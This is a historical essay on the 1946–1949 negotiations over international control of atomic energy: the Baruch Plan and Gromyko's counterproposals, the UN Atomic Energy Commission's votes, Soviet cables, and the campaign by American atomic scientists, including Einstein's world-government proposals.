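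The American delegation nearly conceded the point in its own memorandum. It cited Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises the right of states to defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack without the Council's permission. It suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include certain preparations for atomic war. Other countries could then have acted lawfully against a violator even if the Council was deadlocked, and Baruch need not have challenged the veto.

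I would put the objection more strongly still in the case of the Soviet Union.

Seven governments on the Security Council could have voted to punish a violation, but the punishment would have been a war fought mainly by Americans, and Washington would have decided whether to fight it. The United States had supported the veto in 1945 because the administration would not let the Council order American forces into action without American consent. Baruch did not explain how a majority of the Council could now give such an order.

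His case was stronger when the violator was a smaller country with a powerful ally. If Ruritania were a Soviet ally, a Soviet veto would prevent the Council from ordering sanctions binding on every UN member. The United States could still act, but many countries might stay out. A government thinking of cheating might also expect hesitant opponents to use the deadlock as an excuse for doing nothing. Removing the veto would therefore have had some deterrent value, though a treaty that kept it would still have been worth something.

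The provision also had a diplomatic drawback. The Soviet Union could count on few friendly votes in the United Nations, so without the veto its opponents would decide whether it had broken the treaty and what to do about it. Bechhoefer concluded that Baruch had let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because they could argue about the structure of the United Nations when they might otherwise have had to argue about mines and inspectors. Within the State Department, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* advised Acheson that the talks should keep to what an international authority would do and that it was unwise to take up enforcement yet.

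### The stages as a bargain

Baruch said the treaty should fix the stages of the transition, or at least the means of moving from one to the next, but he proposed no timetable. The table gives the likely order, based on his speech and the covering letter to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

| Step | What the United States gives | What the Soviet Union gives | If the other side then withdraws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
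| Negotiation | Enough information to explain its proposals | Little or nothing | The Soviet Union keeps what it has learned, and the United States keeps its bombs and plants |
| Ratification and creation of the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific information | A promise to accept foreign inspectors and give up its veto on punishment | Much the same, with more American science in Soviet hands |
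| Survey and control of uranium | Access to its own deposits and control of its ore | The location of its deposits, access for foreign geologists and control of its ore | The United States has its bombs and knows where Soviet uranium is; the Soviet Union can take back its mines |
| Transfer and building of plants | Its factories and industrial methods | Sites for the Authority's plants, with foreign staff | The United States still has its bombs; each country can seize the plants on its territory |
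| Full operation | Its bombs and the secret of their design | Continued inspection | Each country can seize plants, but needs months to make bombs |

The United States would have made real concessions before the last step, because it could not take back the scientific information it shared. But the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium, and much else about the country, while the Americans still had bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. If the United States had withdrawn before the final step, the Soviet Union would have been worse off than if it had refused to sign. If the Soviet Union had withdrawn, the United States would have kept its monopoly, at least until the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The journalist I. F. Stone had noticed the problem in April, when he wrote in *The Nation* that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report called for "an immediate quid for a distant quo". A chapter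 of D. F. Fleming's history of the Cold War, *January 1946–July 1949*, quotes his article.

The last step was years away. On 22 August 1946 Groves told a meeting of Baruch's team and American military advisers that the stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946). If the Soviet Union had signed that summer, it would have faced an American monopoly until 1951 or later, but it refused and had its own bomb in 1949. Some officials wanted other conditions met as well. Admiral Leahy advised Baruch that the United States should accept no limit on bomb production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection had proved effective, according to a letter in the State Department records.

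Wallace criticised this bargain in a private letter to Truman on 23 July. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were secrets: how far its atomic research had got, and how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stock of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world, yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards immediately, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Wallace asked Truman to negotiate a treaty with a definite sequence of events, and to consider how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb.

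The Department of Commerce published the letter in September because it seemed about to leak, according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. A week later Wallace met Baruch, who wanted him to correct what he had written. At a press conference on 2 October, Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the impasse, according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* reported the same day Baruch's accusation that Wallace had admitted his errors in private and then failed to sign a correction his own representative had helped to write.

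Baruch was right that the letter misstated who would decide whether the plan went ahead. His speech had called for the treaty to settle how one stage would follow another, so the United States would have had no right to learn Soviet secrets and then choose whether to continue. The uranium survey would also have covered every country, and an international agency would have run it after ratification. At the August meeting, Hancock told the military advisers that the United States could not have sole discretion over when to dispose of its bombs.

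But even with these errors corrected, the Soviet Union still had to make its concessions first. Baruch's team also had not worked out who would certify that a stage was complete. General George Kenney suggested the UN's Military Staff Committee, made up of officers from the five permanent members, and saw it as an advantage that this would preserve the veto. Eberstadt thought it a very good idea, at least for some conditions. The veto would have let the United States stop the process before it had to give up its bombs, even though Baruch was telling the Soviet Union that it could have no veto over punishment.

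### Was the offer sincere?

Historians disagree about what Baruch and his government were trying to do. In *The Winning Weapon*, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the most detailed and reliable account, Gregg Herken stresses how much American officials counted on their monopoly lasting, which gave them little reason to bargain. Barton Bernstein argues that neither government was willing to take the risks that an agreement required. Larry Gerber sees the plan as part of a wider effort to build a world order on American terms, and Shane Maddock sees it as part of an effort to preserve American nuclear supremacy. David Kearn is more favourable and regards it as a serious but flawed attempt at disarmament.

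The case for calling the plan propaganda rests partly on what Baruch's advisers said in August. Groves wanted the negotiations to show the world that Russia had been given every chance to accept a fair plan, whether or not the Americans expected it to. If Russia refused, the United States could be sure of support for whatever it did next, especially from American scientists. Hancock said he had avoided the word "compromise" in public so as not to imply that the Americans were willing to make one, since they had no intention of compromising on the basic principles. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up any hope it had for international control.

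The notes of the same meeting also contain evidence that the advisers meant the plan seriously. They discussed where to put the Authority's large plants, how to certify the stages and how to deal with a violator if no country had bombs. These questions would matter only if the plan went into effect. Admiral Turner thought the United States should open all its industrial plants to inspection if other countries did the same. Eberstadt opposed preparing an alternative plan because people would suspect that the Americans had made the first one unacceptable on purpose and really wanted an atomic alliance against Russia. He was worried about appearances, but he does not sound as if he knew the suspicion was true.

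The advisers were least decided about the bombs themselves. Turner pointed out that the United States had not definitely promised to destroy them, although the public seemed to think it had. He wanted the opinion of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before it made such a promise. Hancock admitted that the team had not decided whether there should be any atomic bombs in the world. Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for a UN force. Eberstadt doubted that other nations would accept this, and suggested that the bombs might pass from American trusteeship to the United Nations and eventually be destroyed. In July, Truman had told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it.

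"Safe offer" seems the best description. Baruch's team would probably have welcomed Soviet acceptance, since it would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors and stopped its bomb programme years before the United States had to disarm. Fleming thought that Lilienthal's group had been entirely sincere and that their plan was a perfect way to preserve the American monopoly until a world authority under American and British guidance could take it over, which can both be true. But when Baruch asked the Soviet Union to rely on American disarmament at the end of the process, his government had not yet decided what to do with the bombs.

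## The Soviet counterproposal and the United Nations negotiations, 1946 to 1949

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate to the UNAEC, answered Baruch's speech five days later, on 19 June 1946. His plan started with the destruction of the American bombs, the step that Baruch had left until last.

### Gromyko's plan

Gromyko (1946) proposed a treaty of eight short articles in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. Signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons and not to make or store them. They would destroy any existing weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty coming into force, and pass laws to punish violators severely within six months. A violation would count as a grave international crime against humanity, but Gromyko did not propose any agency to detect violations.

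The preamble compared the treaty to the existing bans on poison gas and germ warfare. The comparison was weaker than it seemed, because the Geneva Protocol had let the great powers keep their stocks of gas, and a government that used gas could expect gas in return. Gromyko's treaty would have abolished stocks of atomic bombs, so a government that secretly kept a few would have had no atomic retaliation to fear.

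The penalties in the Soviet proposal were supposed to restrain governments, but those same governments would have had to enforce them. In 1946 only a government could afford to make an atomic bomb, and it was unlikely to prosecute its own officials for obeying orders.

The treaty would have come into force only after the Security Council approved it and all five permanent members ratified it. Gromyko's plan kept the veto. According to the news report *Atomic Energy*, he told a private committee meeting on 31 July that the plan did not rely on national action alone, because the Council could impose sanctions on a violator. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed sanctions against itself. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

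### Who would take the risk

Gromyko's draft treaty would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty coming into force. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, would have promised not to make any, and nobody would have had the right to check. The draft did not cover fissionable material or the plants that produced it, so Soviet engineers could legally have gone on building reactors and extracting plutonium until they were close to having a bomb. American officials who were counting on the bomb to offset the Soviet army would have had to trust Stalin to stop there.

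The same gap would have limited what the Americans gave up. They could have kept Oak Ridge, Hanford and perhaps much of their fissionable material, and made new bombs if the treaty collapsed. But without inspectors, they might not have known they needed new bombs until a Soviet one exploded.

The order of steps in Baruch's plan would have left the Soviet Union in the weaker position for years instead of months. The Atomic Development Authority would have mapped Soviet mines and plants for its inspectors, and the map would have been equally useful to American bomber crews.

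Each government had chosen an order of steps that put most of the risk on the other. Stimson's idea of stopping American production at the outset would have divided the risk more evenly, but neither plan included it.

### What the commission could agree on

The UNAEC made all its decisions by a majority of its twelve members. Its talks soon stalled over which steps should come first. On 12 July the Australian minister Herbert Evatt, who chaired a small subcommittee, reported three disagreements: whether a ban on atomic weapons should stand alone or form part of a wider system, what controls the system needed, and how it should relate to the rest of the United Nations.

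On the day Gromyko played down inspection, the committee dealing with control asked the commission's Scientific and Technical Committee, which had one scientist from each member country, whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost daily in August and adopted their report unanimously on 26 September. They found nothing in the available scientific facts to suggest that effective control was "not technologically feasible", according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946).

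The scientists were cautious in their finding. They did not say that any particular system would work, and they left political feasibility to others. The Soviet member voted for the report with the reservation that most of its conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional", because the committee had only limited information. The complaint was fair, since the United States, the only country with working bomb factories, was keeping much of what it knew secret. Still, after September the Soviet delegation could not easily argue that control was technically hopeless.

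From October to December, the delegates and their scientists examined each step in the production of atomic energy, asking how someone might divert material and what would prevent it.

| Activity | Safeguard the commission thought adequate |
| --- | --- |
| Mining and milling uranium and thorium | Inspectors and guards with unrestricted access, who weigh and test the ore themselves |
| Refining it into metal | The same, with the right to shut the plant for cleaning and accounting |
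| Separating uranium-235 | Management by the international agency |
| Extracting plutonium, and running some of the larger reactors | Management by the international agency |
| Small research reactors | A licence and periodic inspection |
| Searching for hidden plants | Wide freedom of movement, with surveys on the ground and from the air |

The agency had to run the separation and extraction plants because nobody could yet measure the material going in and coming out accurately enough for inspectors to notice a theft. For mines, the UN Atomic Energy Commission considered inspection sufficient and international ownership optional, which was closer to Baruch's plan than to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

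The delegates also concluded that it was almost impossible to detect the secret manufacture of a bomb itself. The agency therefore had to stop countries from accumulating fissionable material. This was a serious objection to Gromyko's draft, which banned the step that inspectors were least likely to detect.

### Molotov and the majority

While the scientists worked, Molotov criticised the Baruch Plan in a speech to the General Assembly on 29 October. The UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946) records his complaint that the plan suffered from "a certain amount of egoism". He said it gave control an international appearance but was meant to protect the American monopoly, which could not last in any case. If one side used atomic bombs, he said, it might meet "atomic bombs and something else from the other side".

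Molotov spent more of the speech on the veto than on the bomb. He argued that without the veto, a group of states led by the strongest power could dominate the others by outvoting them. He gave two examples from the Security Council. Soviet troops had stayed on in Iran that spring, and Iran had complained to the Council. Once the troops had left, both governments asked the Council to drop the complaint, but it stayed on the agenda. The Soviet Union had also proposed that every UN member report how many troops it had in other countries. Britain and the United States opposed the idea, several other members followed them, and the Council did not adopt it.

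Molotov left out why Iran had complained, but he was right about the votes. A Soviet official could expect to lose them even without believing in an American conspiracy.

He ended by proposing a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on the military use of atomic energy as its first aim. His four points contained nothing about inspection.

### The cables between Molotov and Stalin

Stalin was then at Sochi, on the Black Sea, and Molotov sent him coded cables from New York under the cover name Druzhkov. The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained copies from Stalin's papers in Moscow, and David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The cables show how the Soviet position on inspection changed that autumn.

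The pressure came first from Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation. On 12 October he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, the former secret police chief who was running the Soviet bomb programme. He warned that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

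Molotov's speech the next day still left out international control. Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, reported on 7 November that American newspapers were "bombarding" the Soviet plan for this omission, because they saw international control as the main advantage of the American plan. He suggested adding a fifth point that would create permanent control bodies with inspectors, within the Security Council system.

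Stalin approved this two days later, with changes. He wanted two separate systems of control (Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*). Control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", he wrote, but control of ordinary armaments should end once countries had made their reductions, because continuing it was "not to our advantage". He wanted the reductions to include navies and air forces, in which the Americans and British were strong. He also thought it might be better to attach an American proposal on inspection to the Soviet one and call the result a Russian-American proposal. He wanted Soviet speakers to stress that their country had never misused the veto.

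Molotov then drafted a text with two commissions, one of them temporary, but had second thoughts about admitting this in public. On 25 November Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, proposed omitting the words that revealed it, since they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise, and raising the point later in the Security Council. Stalin agreed.

Molotov and Stalin were thinking about how their proposals would look. They discussed inspection because the Americans were gaining a propaganda advantage from it, and neither man asked in these messages whether inspectors would make the Soviet Union safer. The remark about constant control is harder to explain as propaganda, because Stalin made it in a secret cable to his foreign minister. He was at least willing to offer permanent atomic inspectors in public and risk having the offer accepted, though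 he may have counted on the veto to keep them harmless.

The Americans meanwhile proposed their own resolution on armaments. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, accepted it as a basis on 3 December and told Molotov to insist on particular wording. The General Assembly passed the resulting resolution unanimously on 14 December. It called for an international control system "within the framework of the Security Council", working through special bodies whose powers would come from a treaty. Soviet diplomats could conclude that the veto would still apply, while American diplomats could conclude that the treaty could set it aside.

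### The vote of 30 December 1946

Baruch wanted a decision before the commission's membership changed at the end of the year. On 5 December he submitted a set of principles for its first report. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946), sent to Moscow, gives the text, under which the permanent members would agree not to use the veto to protect a violator. Other delegations sought softer wording, and the final version provided that nobody who wilfully broke the treaty would have a legal right, "by 'veto' or otherwise", to escape the consequences. The rewording made no difference to Gromyko because he objected to the substance.

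The UNAEC adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The commission could only make recommendations. Some accounts wrongly place the vote in the Security Council. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands, according to Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the New York Herald Tribune.

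The two sides were closer on inspection that day than they had been in June. Gromyko called it indisputable that the control bodies should work by their own rules and decide by majority where appropriate, so he was not asking for a veto over inspectors' daily movements. He still insisted on a veto over punishment, and he wanted to go through the American proposals item by item. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which might have shown how much of the rest the Soviet Union would support, but did not press the idea. Poland's delegate, Oscar Lange, praised the work on basic issues but said his country was abstaining because the great powers had not agreed.

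The UNAEC had not settled the agency's detailed powers or the timetable for the transition to international control, so Kihss was too optimistic in describing the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement. The commission had, however, recommended that it supervise the transition itself and decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin.

This provision mattered to Moscow at least as much as the clause on punishment. If Soviet mines had already been open to the agency and the Americans had said that inspection was not yet good enough for them to give up their bombs, the Soviet Union would have needed seven votes out of twelve to declare the stage complete. Judging by the vote of 30 December, it had two, its own and Poland's, and would have had to win over five of the ten governments that had just voted with Baruch. In theory the United States was taking the same risk,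 since a majority could have ordered it to disarm before it was ready, but it had good reason to think that this would not happen.

### Inspectors without ownership

The Security Council did not resolve the dispute and sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. On 11 June Gromyko presented proposals that finally described a Soviet system of control.

The Soviet Union proposed an International Control Commission with the same member countries as the UN Atomic Energy Commission and a staff from many nations. Its inspectors could enter any facility that mined, made, stored or used atomic materials. They could weigh and analyse the materials, study the production process as far as needed for control, and demand explanations from governments. They would inspect periodically, and could carry out special inspections if they suspected a violation of the ban on atomic weapons. The commission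 would have its own laboratories, and governments would remain free to do any peaceful research.

Gromyko now proposed inspections, which he had not done in June 1946, but governments would still own and run their separation plants and plutonium reactors. The majority had concluded six months earlier that inspectors could not account for the material in such plants even with full access, and Gromyko was offering only periodic visits. He did not include aerial surveys or specify who would decide whether a suspicion was strong enough to justify a special inspection. If inspectors found a violation, the control commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

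The majority kept to its own approach in its second report, in September 1947, which proposed that the agency own uranium once it was mined, as well as the plants that made dangerous amounts of fissionable material. The UNAEC approved the report by ten votes to one, according to *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that American officials compiled for the president. The Soviet Union, which had abstained the year before, voted against it, objecting that an agency controlled by its opponents would manage part of Soviet industry.

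On 17 May 1948 the commission voted nine to two for a third report, which suspended its work on the ground that the Soviet position gave it nothing useful to discuss. The Soviet Union and Ukraine, which had taken Poland's seat, voted against it. The United States asked the Security Council to endorse all three reports. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), on 22 June, Ukraine's delegate, Dmytro Manuilsky, attacked the American proposal, and the Soviet Union vetoed it, the first time a veto had blocked the plan.

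The General Assembly took up the matter that autumn. The Soviet delegation dropped its demand that the ban come first and proposed that a treaty on the ban and a treaty on control take effect together. This partly met the American objection about order, but the inspectors would have had no more power than under the Soviet proposal of 1947. One speaker for the majority said there would be agreement if the Soviet Union subordinated its national sovereignty to the interests of humanity, according to the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948).

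Sweden's delegate, Rickard Sandler, reminded a committee of the UN General Assembly that the UNAEC had never drafted a treaty and that the only draft came from the minority. After more than two years the majority had three reports, but no text in which the United States committed itself to give up its bombs at a definite point. Wu describes the commission's treatment of the transition as inconclusive. The Soviet government was therefore refusing a system before anyone had worked out the transition, which was the most dangerous phase from its point of view.

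### Quotas, and the end of the talks

One possible compromise was a system of quotas limiting how much uranium each country could mine and how much atomic energy it could produce. A country with a small quota would have had less material to divert. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, contains the Soviet government's instructions to its delegates and has "approved" written on it.

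The delegates were to be willing to discuss quotas but not to agree to them. They were to treat any talks as exploratory, use them to learn the other powers' views, and keep returning to the ban on atomic weapons. According to the directive, quotas without a ban would give the Americans and British an excuse to demand a control body, which would "certainly be turned into a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR".

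A handwritten addition to that sentence limits the prediction to a situation in which there was no ban and the Americans and British had a large stock of bombs. The directive also argues against the idea that quotas might be constructive, or useful against the American plan, which suggests that some Soviet officials had been arguing for them.

The Assembly had asked the six permanent members of the UNAEC (the five great powers and Canada) to look for common ground in private. They found none, and on 29 July 1949 the UNAEC reported to the Security Council that further discussion would be useless until they found some.

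A month later, on 29 August, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Americans no longer had a monopoly to bargain with. On 24 October, the six powers approved an interim report that recorded their continuing disagreement. In the UN General Assembly that November, an opponent of the Soviet proposals still objected that they would ban atomic weapons without effective means of enforcement. The negotiations stopped the same month.

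### What did Stalin want?

Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Soviet scientists started their first reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the UNAEC voted, and the reactor that made plutonium for the first bomb started up in June 1948, the month of the Soviet veto. The Soviet Union had no obligation to slow its programme during the UN talks. Each year of argument brought it closer to having a bomb, which would strengthen its position if serious bargaining ever began.

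Gromyko may have been negotiating in good faith despite the Soviet programme. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks, and exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. A government that hoped for an agreement but did not expect one would have pursued such a programme too. But the programme made Baruch's terms harder to accept, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop it first.

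Fear of inspection fits the evidence too. Stalin did not want inspectors to stay on after a reduction in conventional forces, and the quota directive assumed that a control body would work for the Americans. The agency in the majority's plan could have surveyed the Soviet Union from the air. The Soviet state kept even routine economic figures secret, so allowing such surveys would have been a large concession whether or not there was a bomb programme to find.

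Official Soviet writers said for decades that Moscow had offered real disarmament in 1946 and that Washington had blocked it to preserve its monopoly. In his essay for the Wilson Center, Holloway doubts that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement was possible, or even desirable. He thinks they wanted to keep the Americans from gaining any political advantage from the bomb, and therefore criticised the Baruch Plan while presenting a coherent alternative. The cables support him, because in them Molotov and Stalin took great care over wording and how the Americans might attack it, but showed no interest in how to reach a deal.

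Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Gromyko's explanation was that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Gromyko was well placed to know, but he was recalling this in old age, and his account was published in 2009 in a book by his son. If that was Stalin's reasoning, his refusal rested partly on a guess about the Americans, which was reasonable given how undecided Baruch's own advisers were.

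Stalin would probably not have stopped his programme on any terms the United States offered between 1946 and 1949. It is much less certain whether he would have stopped it on better terms. Most of the published cables come from the last three months of 1946, after both sides had taken their positions. They contain no discussion from June of whether to accept Baruch's plan, and no indication of the terms, if any, on which Stalin would have gone without a bomb.

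## The atomic scientists' campaign for international control

While the diplomats argued in New York, many of the scientists who had built the bomb were trying to win over the American public. They believed that people who understood the bomb would insist on international control, and that the government would then have to pursue it seriously.

### Organising after Hiroshima

James Franck, Leo Szilard and others from the project's Chicago laboratory founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago in September 1945, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007). Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had persuaded Albert Einstein in 1939 to warn Roosevelt about German atomic research. In December the group began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, edited by Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped draft the Franck Report.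 In 1946, seven associations of scientists and engineers combined to form the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington-based organization that tried to influence government policy, according to SNAC's *Atomic Scientists. Miscellaneous Records 1945-1964*.

Early in 1946 the Federation published *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Bohr and others. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. Wittner (2024) reports in *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* that the book sold more than 100,000 copies.

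Einstein and Szilard set up the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946 to raise money for this work. Einstein, who had not worked on the bomb, was chairman because he was the most famous scientist alive. The vice-chairman was Harold Urey, a chemist who had directed wartime research on separating uranium isotopes. The other trustees included Szilard, the physicist Hans Bethe and the chemist Linus Pauling.

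The committee first asked the public for $200,000. By January 1947 Einstein (1947) was asking possible donors for $1,000,000 in a letter that included the warning "there is no secret and there is no defense". The committee passed money to the Federation, the *Bulletin* and a group that educated the public about atomic energy. Its trustees went on lecture tours, and its records include a film, *The atomic bomb: peace or disaster?*, and recordings of a conference at Princeton in November 1947, according to AIP's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists records, 1946-1951*.

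### Three claims about the bomb

The scientists argued for international control on the grounds that the United States could not keep the secret of the bomb for long, that no defence against it existed, and that the Soviet Union would have its own within a few years.

The scientists were right that the secret would not last. The most valuable information was that a bomb would work, and everyone knew that after Hiroshima. An article in the IAEA's bulletin later made the same point, adding that any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could then build one eventually. The American government also published an account of the project, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. Spies ended the secret even sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet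 bomb was a close copy. He probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two, but Soviet scientists tested a design of their own in 1951, so they would have succeeded without him.

The scientists' forecast of a Soviet bomb was also good. In *One World or None*, Bethe and the physicist Frederick Seitz estimated that a determined country could repeat the American work in about five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, while Groves had talked of it taking as many as twenty.

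The claim about defence has held up too. In the Second World War, an air force that lost a tenth of its bombers in a raid had suffered badly, but the rest had still got through. With atomic bombs, just one aircraft getting through could destroy a city. Countries have since built interceptors that can stop some missiles, but no country can reliably stop a large attack.

The Emergency Committee went further in a list of "facts" that it said all scientists accepted. It claimed that any war would bring the use of atomic bombs, that these would surely destroy civilisation, and that the only solution was international control and eventually the abolition of war. These were political predictions, on which physicists had no special authority. The committee left out deterrence: governments without a defence might still avoid atomic war because they feared retaliation. Contrary to the first prediction,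 the United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 without using its atomic bombs.

### What Americans already believed

Pollsters had been asking Americans about the bomb since August 1945. The figures below come from Jackson (1946), *The Quarter's Polls*, a compilation that gives the dates when pollsters released their results.

| Pollster and release date | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
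| Gallup, September and 27 October 1945 | Should the new UN Security Council control "the secret of making atomic bombs", or should the United States "keep this secret to itself"? | UN control: 14% in September, 17% in October. United States: 73%, then 71% |
| Gallup, 27 October | Can the United States keep the secret, or "do you think other nations will develop atomic bombs?" | Can keep it: 22%. Others will develop bombs: 65% |
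| National Opinion Research Center, 24 November | For its defence, should the country rely more on "our own ability to make better atomic bombs" or on a world organisation that stops anyone using them? | Own ability: 43%. World organisation: 48% |
| Fortune, 30 November | How long will another country take "if we don't give them any help at all"? | About five years or less: 65.6%. Never: 4.5% |

Most Americans therefore accepted two of the scientists' three claims before the *Bulletin* published its first issue, but by about four to one they still wanted to keep the secret. The wording of the question probably contributed to that margin, since Gallup asked about handing something valuable to a council on which the Soviet Union sat. When the National Opinion Research Center asked about relying on a world organisation, without mentioning a secret, opinion was almost evenly divided.

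Americans also feared the bomb. In December 1945, 83 per cent told the Center that another world war would bring a very real danger of atomic bombs killing most of the world's city people. But in the Fortune poll, 47 per cent thought the bomb had made a future war less likely, and only 16 per cent thought more likely. When Gallup asked in October what the most important problem of the coming year would be, 2 per cent named control of the bomb.

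A more detailed study followed in the summer of 1946, when researchers interviewed people before and after the American tests at Bikini. Eberhart (1947), who reported the results in the *Bulletin*, found that 98 per cent had heard of the bomb but that a third could not say what the United Nations was for. Those who knew of the organisation were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most of them thought this meant giving the secret to foreign countries. Many had just said that other countries would soon have bombs anyway, but did not connect the two answers.

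Half the people in the study said they were not worried about the bomb at all. Only one in seven of them gave a reason such as the American monopoly or a future defence. Most of the rest accepted that the bomb was dangerous but thought they could do nothing about it or left it to the government, and one person said the building business was too complicated to leave time for worrying about it.

Eberhart's findings are strong evidence against fear as a method of persuasion. The scientists had assumed that people were calm because they did not know the facts, so they repeated the facts in more frightening detail. But people could believe every word of Morrison's essay and still conclude that nobody would dare to start a war, or that the United States should stay ahead. Time reported a later Gallup poll in which 70 per cent wanted the country to go on making atomic bombs, up from 61 per cent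 in May 1946. The campaign also gave frightened readers little to do beyond supporting international control, which their own government was already proposing and the Soviet Union was refusing.

### An agency or a world government

The scientists disagreed about how much power nations should give up. Oppenheimer, who had supplied much of the thinking behind the Atomic Development Authority, wanted an international body with great power in one field. Rabinowitch took a similar view in a statement for the Chicago group, which Wittner quotes. He thought a world government was unlikely to form before the arms race became acutely dangerous, so controls had to come first.

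Einstein thought this was not enough. According to Wittner's *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* (2025), he had belonged to a German group that called for a world government during the First World War. In September 1945 he wrote to Oppenheimer to criticise a statement by scientists that left nations as the highest authority. Oppenheimer replied that other scientists had written the statement, but he defended its caution. He wrote that American history up to the Civil War showed how hard it was to create a federal authority over societies with very different values (*Arms Control*, a section of Walter Isaacson's biography of Einstein).

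Einstein set out his case in the *Atlantic Monthly* that November, in an article he dictated to the broadcaster Raymond Swing. He argued that the bomb had only made an old problem more urgent. Powerful sovereign states would always go to war eventually, because each had to arm against the others and none had to obey a common law. An agreement on one weapon would leave the cause of war in place, and in a long war governments would make the weapon again.

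Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that Einstein therefore wanted the United States to offer the secret of the bomb to a world government, and opposed giving it to the United Nations or the Soviet Union. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found this government. He proposed that the Soviets write the first draft of its constitution, to reduce their distrust. The world government would control all military forces and could intervene in countries where a minority was oppressing the majority. Einstein admitted that it might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more.

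By the autumn of 1947 the UN talks were deadlocked. In an open letter to the General Assembly that October, Einstein proposed putting the Assembly above the Security Council and having the people of each country elect its delegates directly. If the Soviet Union stayed out, he argued, the other countries should form a partial world government covering at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial areas and keep membership open. In Einstein (1947), *Atomic War or Peace*, a second *Atlantic* article, he added that no member should be allowed to secede, and acknowledged that this might lead to civil war. The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reprints the passage.

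Einstein was right about a weakness in Oppenheimer's scheme, since the Authority could not have defended its own plants. But even if only a world government could end war, that did not mean anyone could create one in time. Stalin had refused to let an international agency run his uranium mines, and Einstein was asking him to give up his army as well.

Urey and the Emergency Committee also came to support a world government. Einstein still opposed forcing the Soviet Union to join. In letters from 1948, he argued that the Soviets should see for themselves that aggression would gain them nothing and that membership had advantages, according to History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*.

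### The Soviet scientists' answer

In November 1947, four leading Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov, A. N. Frumkin, A. F. Ioffe and N. N. Semyonov, replied to Einstein's open letter in "Dr. Einstein's Mistaken Notions". They argued that a world government would serve American big business, which needed foreign markets and found national independence an obstacle. Direct elections, they said, would mean little in colonies and other countries that the great powers dominated. They said the Soviet people had won their independence in a revolution, had defended it against foreign invasions, and would not now hand it to a majority of capitalist states. They warned that a world government formed without the Soviet Union would be a coalition against it.

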